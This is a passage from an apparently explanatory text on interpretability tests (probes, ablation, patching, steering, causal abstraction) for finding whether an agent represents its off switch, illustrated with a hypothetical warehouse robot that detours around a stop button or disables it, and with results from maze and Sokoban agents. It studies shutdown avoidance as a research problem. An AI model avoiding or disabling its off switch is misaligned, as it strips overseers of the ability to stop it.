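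Zero is not always a neutral value. If v · h averages 5 when the button is armed and 3 when it is disarmed, zero is well past "disarmed" and may be a value the network never produces. Setting v · h to the midpoint, 4, is then better, using h′ = h − (v · h − 4)v.

If ablation closes the gap, the robot's choices in those states depended on information along v. That information may not be about the switch, because v may also encode the low value of the corridor. If ablation changes nothing, the network may encode the same information in another direction. A new probe trained on h′ can check for this.

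When a concept occupies several directions, researchers should remove them together, because removing overlapping directions one at a time can undo earlier removals. For example, removing (1, 0) from (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and removing (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along (1, 0). To remove the directions together, Wang and colleagues write them as the rows of a matrix V and use h′ = (I − P)h, where P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V and ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, which exists even if some directions are redundant.

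### Swapping activations between matched runs

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's output on that sentence, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

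For the robot, the two runs should be a matched pair that differs only in the button's wiring. Researchers can swap a whole layer, the whole recurrent memory, or only the part along v. To copy that part from run A into run B, they compute

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Researchers then compare the probability of the detour in the patched run with its probability in each original run. Copying the disarmed value into an armed run tests whether the armed value is necessary for the detour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. Since both values come from real runs, researchers don't have to choose a neutral value or decide how far to shift the representation.

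A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that location. In a matched pair, this includes the consequences of the switch as well as the switch itself. If patching a layer sends the robot on the detour, this may be only because the layer now encodes a low value for the corridor. Patching in activations from the oil corridors can help test this, because oil lowers the robot's return as much as an armed switch does. If these activations have the same effect as those from an armed corridor, both sets probably represent value or danger. A stricter test gives the oil its own lever, in a different place from the button. Activations that represent the armed switch should then send the robot to the button, not the lever.

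### Adding a direction

Steering needs only one run. Researchers choose a strength α and replace h with

h′ = h + αv

A natural unit for α is the gap between the average values of v · h in armed and disarmed states. Adding one gap in a disarmed corridor should make the robot act as if the button worked, and subtracting one gap in an armed corridor should do the reverse. The researchers record the probability of the detour at each value of α. If the probability rises with α, adding the direction is enough to produce the detour in those states.

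Intervention is the weakest of the three tests when used alone, because a large enough change to the representation can alter almost any output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. A robot whose features were changed that much might take the detour because of a process that never occurs when it works normally in the warehouse.

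### The share of an effect

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, asks how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the state of the switch, the outcome is the robot's preference for the detour, and the intermediate variable is a component C of the network. Let m be the log-odds of the detour, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The share of the effect that passes through C is then

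share = (m_armed − m_patched) / (m_armed − m_disarmed)

where m_patched comes from an armed run with C copied from the matching disarmed run. If the robot takes the detour with probability 0.9 when the switch is armed and 0.1 when it is not, the log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2. A patch that reduces the probability to 0.5 gives log-odds of zero and a share of 50 per cent. The share is negative if the patch makes the detour more likely, and exceeds 100 per cent if the patch overshoots.

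Makelov and colleagues use a similar measure for language models, dividing the fall in a model's preference for the right answer by the original preference. They favour it over counting changed answers because a patch can consistently halve the preference but almost never change the answer, even though three such contributions together would change it. A researcher who recorded only which route the robot took could overlook a contributing component for the same reason.

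### When the agent has two records

The shares of different components need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an agent disables its switch when a + b > 0.5, where a and b are two records of the switch that both equal 1 when it is armed and 0 when it is not.

| State and intervention | a + b | Agent disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, no intervention | 2 | Yes |
| Armed, a removed | 1 | Yes |
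| Armed, b removed | 1 | Yes |
| Armed, both removed | 0 | No |
| Disarmed, no intervention | 0 | No |
| Disarmed, a set to 1 | 1 | Yes |

Either record alone is enough to produce the behaviour, so a researcher who removed only a would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use its record of the switch. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, removing either record would stop the behaviour, and setting one record to 1 in a disarmed state would have no effect. Testing both removing and setting records therefore shows whether the agent uses them and how it combines them.

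To find b, the researchers can train a new probe after removing a. If the new probe still reads the switch, they remove its direction too, and repeat until probes do no better than chance, testing the agent's behaviour after each removal. They can also measure how strongly the agent prefers to disable the switch. If the log-odds of disabling it were 4(a + b − 0.5), removing a would reduce them from 6 to 2. The agent would still disable the switch 88 per cent of the time, but the fall in log-odds would show that a affects the decision.

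Sometimes the second record appears only after the first is removed. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others (2023) in which removing one component of a language model activated later components that are normally inactive. The robot's surroundings can have the same effect. If an experimenter erases "armed" from the robot's memory at one step, a glowing lamp in the next image may restore it.

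The researchers can detect this kind of compensation by comparing the later layers with and without the ablation and looking for components that become active only with it. They can then repeat the ablation while holding a suspected backup at the value it had in the intact run. If the robot now changes its route, it normally relies on the removed record, and the backup had compensated for the loss. The first ablation is still useful to an operator without this extra step, because it shows that removing that record alone would not change what the robot does.

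### Keeping the intervention in place while the agent acts

Most of these methods come from work on language models that give a single answer. An agent makes a sequence of choices, and a change in one is weak evidence about the rest. The robot may have been almost indifferent between two moves, so any disturbance would have reversed its choice. Or it may step into the corridor, receive a new image and turn back. Disabling the switch in the off-switch gridworld takes several steps, and no single step shows whether the agent would complete them all.

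Small effects can also build up over many steps. Suppose a route has 12 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and an ablation reduces the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 per cent. The chance of completing the route falls from 89 to 28 per cent, but a test on one step would show a drop of only nine percentage points.

A closed-loop test applies the intervention at every step and lets the agent's changed actions determine what it observes next. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran this kind of test on two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before each round, the players exchanged short, nonbinding messages.

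To find a direction, Lorè and colleagues showed the models messages that proposed mutual benefit and messages that put the sender's own score first, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. Each kind appeared equally often after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected, so the direction could not simply encode that player's last move. They used 65 per cent of the recorded decisions to build the direction and kept the rest for testing.

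They then removed the direction by projection each time a model chose an action, but not when it wrote a message. At every second layer they compared 60 games played this way with 60 ordinary games that had the same settings and random seeds, and measured how often a player switched actions from one round to the next. At layer 22 of Qwen, switching rose from 6.0 to 70.0 per cent. Within each round the model still strongly favoured one action, with an entropy of 0.125 compared with a maximum of 0.693, so removing the direction had made it alternate confidently rather than choose at random.

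In a one-step test, Lorè and colleagues also added the direction to the activations for a single decision and measured how much the model's preference between the two actions shifted. The table gives this shift per unit of strength, after subtracting the shift caused by a random direction of equal length.

| Layer | Qwen, one step | Qwen, change in switching | Falcon, one step | Falcon, change in switching |
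|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 points | 0.030 | −5.0 points |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 points | 0.035 | +58.1 points |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 points | 0.028 | +52.0 points |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 points | 0.025 | +13.3 points |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 points | 0.023 | +30.6 points |

At layer 26 of Qwen, the direction clearly shifted single decisions, but removing it throughout play had no detectable effect on switching. At layer 20, the direction shifted single decisions less, but removing it throughout play significantly increased switching. So the one-step results predicted behaviour over a whole game poorly. However, the one-step test added the direction and the closed-loop test removed it, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference between sufficiency and necessity.

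Lorè and colleagues compared steering along this direction with steering along random ones, but they did not test the effect of removing random directions during play. They acknowledge that their result therefore doesn't show that the effect is specific to this direction. The two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the direction may represent a recommended move as much as an attitude to the other player.

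In a closed-loop test of the warehouse robot, each ablated episode would be paired with an intact one that has the same floor plan and random seed. The test would measure whether the robot disabled the switch and whether it still reached the loading bay. Once the two episodes diverge, the robots are in different places and see different things, so later differences in their actions may have little to do with the ablation at that moment. One-step tests remain useful for finding where in the network and when in the episode the record matters.

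### States the network never produces

All of these tests assume that the network could plausibly produce the altered activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention violate this assumption. Suppose two activations are both 1 when the button is armed and both 0 when it is not. Patching only one of them gives (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

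If the mismatch has no effect on later layers, the study calls the divergence harmless. If it activates a process that is normally inactive, the study calls the divergence pernicious, because the behaviour may change as predicted for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that without a principled way to separate the two cases, researchers cannot tell whether a successful intervention supports a claim about the natural mechanism. Distance from normal activations isn't enough to separate them, since a large change may lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, and a small one may cross a threshold.

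A partial answer is to measure how unusual the altered states are and compare them with equally unusual states elsewhere. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions on the language model Gemma 3 at a position in the text that appeared to carry its confidence in its answer. The altered activations had between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, close to the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Interventions at the next position disturbed the activations by a similar amount but changed the model's reported confidence very differently. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison is less helpful for ruling out a hidden process that exists only at the first position.

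### Matching the network to an algorithm

Manipulating a direction in a network can also change behaviour predictably even though the network never uses that direction. This is most likely to happen when researchers search for directions by their effects, as is common in work on causal abstraction.

Causal abstraction treats an explanation of a network as a simpler algorithm with named variables. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the basic definitions, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks. Roughly, the algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For the robot, the algorithm might be "if the switch is armed and the button is within reach, press the button; otherwise take the shortest route", with "armed" and "within reach" as its inner variables.

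An interchange intervention takes the value of "armed" from one episode and inserts it into another, in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then produce the same action. This test is more demanding than checking whether a patch has an effect, because it includes cases where the patch should change nothing. For example, when the button is out of reach, the robot should still take its shortest route after "armed" is changed.

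Researchers seldom know in advance which part of the network corresponds to "armed". Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds it by rotating the activation space and treating a fixed number of the new coordinates as the variable. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that swapping those coordinates makes the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

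### Patches that activate a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues used a network with three hidden units to show how such a search can go wrong. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Let x be 1 when the switch is armed and 0 when it is not. The first unit tracks the switch but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Only the third carries the switch's state to the output.

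The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. Patching along v from an armed run into a disarmed run changes the hidden activations from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if the switch were armed. The patch uses variation in the first unit to activate the second, without involving the third.

The other tests are misleading in the same way. Ablating v in an armed run changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which makes the output 0. Steering along v raises or lowers the output smoothly, and a probe along v recovers the switch's state perfectly. So a direction can pass all three causal tests without being part of the route the network normally uses.

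To show the problem, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into its disconnected part and the remainder. In the small network, patching along either part alone does nothing, while patching along the third unit has the full effect. They found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". It appears to do this partly by tracking which name came first. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction for that information in the hidden units of one layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

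| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer's hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the layer's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

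A fall of 100 per cent means the preference has disappeared. The direction in the hidden units loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and confirming a direction's role by other means.

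Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. Rotating the hidden layer of their small network makes the illusory direction look like the real one, and the real one look like a combination of disconnected and dormant parts. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that units and layers are meaningful parts of the network.

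For an off switch, it seems safest to patch the robot's whole recurrent memory before searching for a direction within it. If swapping the entire memory between matched runs doesn't change the robot's route, but patching a single direction in that memory appears to, the result for that direction is suspect. Either patching the direction activated a normally dormant pathway in the network, or something else in the memory normally cancels the direction's effect.

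### Mappings that fit almost any hypothesis

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but information may not lie along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search may use any reversible mapping, any algorithm can perfectly match any network that solves the same task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can produce every possible output. With such a search, a perfect match is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

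The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on the task of choosing between two names, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The mappings reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. In effect, the mappings had learned the task themselves, as a large probe can memorise labels.

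Rotations were more reliable. Their accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's performance during training. But it sometimes exceeded that performance, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues could give no formal reason to prefer rotations, but they advise using linear mappings when there is reason to believe the feature is linear.

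Testing the mapping on new data is a further check, because the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on others. The flexible mappings did poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from training. For the warehouse robot, researchers should fit a mapping on some floor plans, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. A difference of means is less risky, because nobody adjusts it to produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

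### Controls for a credible result

Random directions show how much any disturbance of the same size would change the agent's behaviour. For steering, the control is to add a random vector of equal length. For ablation, removing a random direction is usually too weak a control. In a layer of 500 units, a random direction accounts on average for only 0.2 per cent of the squared length of h, so removing it barely changes h. A better control is to subtract a random vector of the same length as the component removed along v. If v were no different from a random direction, it would have a larger effect than all of 99 such vectors only about one time in 100.

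Researchers should also check, as in Harding's test, that decisions unrelated to the switch stay the same. Wang and colleagues include a similar check in their work on language models, counting a steered response as a success only if it is also coherent. For the robot, researchers could count a change of route only if the robot still completes its delivery.

The intervention should work both ways. Changing the represented state of the switch from armed to disarmed should send the robot down the corridor, and the reverse change should send it on the detour. General damage might make the robot abandon a detour, but it is much less likely to make the robot set out for a button it had no reason to press. If only one of the changes works, the agent may also store the switch's state elsewhere, and the researchers should check for this before rejecting the candidate representation.

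Finally, as the intervention strength α increases from zero to one natural gap, the probability of the detour should rise from its disarmed level of 10 per cent towards its armed level of 90 per cent, either gradually or with a jump at some threshold, and then level off. If the probability does not change until α reaches five gaps, the intervention probably changes the robot's behaviour through a mechanism that the robot's own record of the switch never affects.

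## What these tests have found in game-playing agents

Researchers have combined probes with interventions on several agents that play maze and puzzle games. None of these agents had an off switch. The experiments looked for records of where a goal is, what the agent will do later, and where another agent is heading. These experiments are the best available evidence of how well the methods work on a trained agent.

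### An agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that walks through random mazes to find cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode.

When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead. They recorded 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that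 has to follow the corridors. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent has at least two goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activations followed the cheese when it moved. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the agent when it isn't.

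Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent's choice mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that affects it. An experimenter could test a representation of an off switch in the same way, by replacing the candidate activations with ones from a different floor plan, first with the switch in the same state and then in the opposite state.

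The result was weaker when averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes. The agent's action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when its activations were replaced with ones from random mazes, and by 0.88 per cent when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues note that this average doesn't show whether the changes were small at many squares or large at a few important ones. The same problem would arise with a stop button, which matters mostly where the robot chooses its route.

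### Redirecting the agent with one activation

The researchers also tried to redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to 5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square of a maze in turn and calculated the probability that the agent would take each step of the direct path there. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. In 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The score measures individual steps, not how often the agent reached its target. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.65, the agent completes the path without a detour only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

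Success also depended on where the target square was in the maze. The agent starts at the bottom left, and it was less likely to reach squares further from the path between there and the top right corner. The edit still raised the probability at every distance. An intervention on a switch could likewise work in one corridor but fail in another where a different goal or habit is stronger, so experimenters should report results by location.

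Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the agent better than any of the edits did. This suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location outside the 11 channels, much as the CoinRun agent's network did with buzzsaws.

To steer the agent, the researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect, possibly because the cheese was already in view. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, so it seems to represent cheese at a particular place. A vector computed from a stop button on one wall might similarly fail when the button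 moves to another wall.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a block at the top right, which ranged from one square to 15 × 15 squares depending on the agent. The agents trained with the two smallest blocks did not pursue cheese outside the top right region. An agent that always meets its stop button in the same spot may likewise learn little about the button itself.

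### Future moves in Sokoban

The cheese is visible at every step, whereas an interruption lies in the future. Sokoban agents are a closer comparison, because researchers have found representations of moves that the agents have not yet made. In this game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents use a recurrent network called a DRC, whose three layers each run three times before every action. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 channels per layer for each square, so a researcher can probe the memory for one square at a time.

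In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never. The researchers assigned these labels by letting the agent finish the episode and then looking back at what it did.

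Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, using only the 32 activations for the square in question. Because most squares have the label "never", the team scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes so that rare classes count equally. The probes scored far higher than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network appears to store each future move at the square where it will happen.

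In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues probed a similar agent for more concepts and tested most of them by intervention. When they added a fixed multiple of a probe's weight vector p to the activations, the agent began to act at random. They therefore made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

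If the output is already above α, the activations stay as they are. The table shows how often the agent then did what the edited memory indicated. The best-case measure counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The researchers added it because the agent would not push a box somewhere it would obviously get stuck, whatever they wrote into its memory.

| Concept | Probe F1 | Agent followed the edit, on average | Best case |
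|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Whether the agent is walking in a circle | 31.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's own direction, but editing along the next-box probe had less effect. Only the direction of the next box push was both easy to decode and strongly tied to the agent's actions.

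The last row of the table covers an agent that sometimes walks in a circle at the start of an episode without touching a box, although every step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this gives the network more time to compute. When they made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead, it then followed the same path for 30 steps or more in at least 60 per cent of levels. Yet a linear probe detected the circling poorly. Its F1 was 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for a probe that always predicts "yes". That baseline implies that the agent was circling in only about 7 per cent of the test states. The researchers conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a circle, but the evidence shows only that a linear probe can't detect such a representation. The circling is still systematic behaviour for which nobody has found a matching representation,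 and a robot's detours around a stop button could be similar.

Some facts were hard to read from single squares. Probes on one square at a time explained between 41.0 and 79.2 per cent of the variance in the network's estimate of future reward, depending on the layer, while probes on the whole board explained at least 97.7 per cent. Whether a switch is armed may also depend on the whole situation, so a researcher who probed only the button's square could miss it.

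### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded moves as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan became a better prediction of the agent's later actions.

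One test used levels that contain a trap. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the agent's plan grows backwards from the far end, a longer corridor should require more computation before the agent avoids the trap. With corridors of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time. With corridors of 14 squares, it had to stand still for three steps to do the same.

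The researchers also added and removed walls during play, which is perhaps the closest any of these experiments comes to connecting or disconnecting an off switch. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent could change its plan. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in three of the five examples shown and kept the old plan in the other two. Five hand-built examples do not give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a robot might keep avoiding a corridor after a technician disconnects the stop button, simply because the network does not revise a plan that still works.

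### Steering the plan

To test whether the agent follows its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had moved that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so the test was closed-loop and also checked for general damage. They ran it on 200 levels in which the agent had to walk one of the two routes and 200 in which it had to push a box along one. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

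| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five sets. Almost any disturbance along the short route can probably divert the agent, and there is only one other route. An off-switch experiment with a corridor and a detour would have the same weakness. If a random vector sends the robot on the detour a third of the time, a success rate of 56 per cent is only modest evidence, and five random vectors are too few to show how high a success rate chance alone could produce.

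A second experiment is harder to explain as disruption, because a random disturbance seldom makes an agent solve a puzzle, though it can easily make the agent worse. Bush and colleagues collected 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. When they wrote part of the right plan into the agent's memory, for example that it would push the first box out of the way, it solved many levels it would otherwise have failed. The equivalent test for an off switch would be to write "disarmed" into the memory of a robot that is taking a needless detour and see whether it goes straight down the corridor.

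The effect of an edit can be brief. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a roundabout route into the agent's memory for four steps. The agent followed the route during those steps, then switched to a simpler path as soon as they stopped writing it. The board was in full view, so the network could work out a better plan from the next image. A single edit to the record of a hidden switch might last much longer, because nothing in view would restore the original.

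### From probes to single channels

A year later, Taufeeque and a partly different group studied the same network again in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found they didn't need probes. They inspected all 96 memory channels by hand and classified 59 as "path channels", which hold future moves of the boxes or the agent. Of the other 37, some held only the next action, some marked objects such as targets, and 21 had no clear meaning.

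To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network refill them from the observation and its other channels. Erasing the path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent. This ablation would suit tests involving a hidden switch, since it removes only what the agent remembers. The robot should behave as before if a lamp shows that the switch is armed, but lose track if it has to remember a technician.

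The researchers then edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the results with those of edits based on probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for future box moves | 86.3% |
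| Probe for future box moves | 82.5% |
| Channels for future agent moves | 53.2% |
| Probe for future agent moves | 20.7% |

The probes also gave weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the path channels. This made little difference for the boxes, but for the agent's own moves, editing the path channels was more than twice as effective as steering along the probe's direction. If steering with a probe doesn't change what an agent does, the probe may be the reason.

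The channels that hold the next action scored highest. They are close to the output, and editing them is almost the same as choosing the action for the agent. A high success rate therefore does not show that a researcher has found the reason for a choice. In a robot at the entrance to a corridor, a representation of "turn left" would be easier to edit than one of "the button works", but editing it would reveal much less about why the robot chose its route.

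Examining the channels directly also changed an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes and could not find several plans in the network at the same time, or a mechanism for choosing between them. The later study found both in the same network. In a level with two equally good routes, the channels for both routes were active at first, and within a couple of steps the slightly stronger set suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two sets, both plans stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other trained networks.

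The study also found that walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The network's weights spread these values back along a planned path, erasing it and leaving room for another. If such a network learned to avoid a working stop button, it might do so by treating the corridor as blocked. A probe trained to detect "armed" from the corridor's squares might then be detecting "blocked" instead. A researcher could check by testing the probe on corridors closed by an ordinary wall.

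### A partner's destination

An interruption depends on someone else's actions, unlike the agent's own plans. A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a small experiment on whether agents represent what another agent intends to do. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and have to reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each knows its own goal but not its partner's, and they lose points if they collide. The network is a modified DRC, so it can gather evidence about the partner's goal from its movements.

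Linear probes trained to read the partner's corridor from the first agent's memory had a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start of the episode, about chance for three corridors, and 0.903 by step five. Adding a probe's vector for a chosen corridor to the agent's memory during play slightly shifted the action probabilities at that step but did not change the agent's later behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector (1.35 times as large).

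The intervention failed, so the post does not show that the agent uses what the probe reads. The post suggests that the probe's direction differs from the one the policy depends on, as it did for the agent's own moves in Sokoban. Another possible reason is that the agent can still see its partner, whose next move could immediately correct a false record. An agent with a clear path to its own corridor may also have little reason to act on where its partner is going.

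The probe result is also weak evidence. By step five, the partner may already be in or near its corridor, so some of the 0.903 may come from the partner's position alone. A probe on the raw observation could show how much, but the post gives no score for one. Both agents also share one set of weights, so, as the author points out, the apparent record of the partner's intent may be a by-product of a network that has learned to pursue all three goals itself.

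The author next tried a cooking game, Overcooked, with agents whose memory was a single list of 64 numbers with no spatial layout. Injecting the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell what the edit had made the agent do. Many agents have this kind of memory, and an experimenter looking there for a representation of an off switch couldn't read it square by square.

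### How an off switch differs from these concepts

The successful studies tested for concepts that the agent needs in every episode and that a person can check against the board. Some facts about an off switch meet these criteria much less well.

| Concept | What the agent can see of it | What determines it | When it affects reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | The cheese itself | The level | In every episode |
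| Where a box will go next | The board, from which a plan follows | The agent | In every episode |
| Which corridor a partner will take | The partner's movements so far | The partner | When the two might collide |
| Whether the switch is armed | Perhaps only an earlier sign | Whoever connects it | When the route passes the switch |
| Whether an interruption is coming | Perhaps nothing | Other people or chance | Possibly very rarely |

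The most important difference is that a planned move is one of the agent's own actions, whereas a record that the switch is armed is a reason for choosing one route over another. If a network chooses its actions by following a plan, writing a new move into the plan should change the action directly. The record of the switch can affect the action only through further calculation. The experiment that marked a short route as "never" is the closest these studies come to a detour, but it edited the plan itself. A similar edit could send a warehouse robot round the corridor whether or not its network represents the button. To show that the button is the reason for the detour, a researcher would have to change the record of the button and see the plan change as a result.

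A Sokoban plan can forecast almost perfectly because the network controls what it forecasts. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot stops in the corridor, even an excellent forecast would be a probability of one half on every trip. To test for such a forecast, a researcher would have to vary the probability between episodes and check whether the probe's output changes with it.

A switch also provides far less data than the board does. Each step of a Sokoban episode gives a label for each of 64 squares. The median solution for the training levels takes about 30 steps, so 3,000 episodes of that length yield nearly six million labels, although many are almost duplicates. A switch that stays in one state throughout an episode gives only 3,000 independent examples, and if it is armed in one episode out of a hundred, only 30 of those are positive. The whole-board probes in the 2024 study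 had 6,400 inputs per layer, and a linear probe with more inputs than examples can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Averaging each channel over the board reduces the inputs to 64, which barely lowered accuracy for the estimate of future reward.

No published study appears to have probed a reinforcement learning agent for a stop button, an interruption or the end of an episode. In the maze game, reaching the cheese ends the episode but also earns the reward, so the experiments can't separate the two. The Sokoban network would be convenient to test first because Taufeeque and colleagues have released it. During its training, every unfinished episode stopped at a random point between 91 and 120 steps, and its recurrent memory could in principle count them. Taufeeque and colleagues did not probe for a step count, and the agent may have had little reason to learn one. Its training discounted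 rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so at step 30, when it has typically finished a level, a reward at step 91 counts for only about 16 per cent of its value.

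## Shutdown requests and internal states in language-model agents

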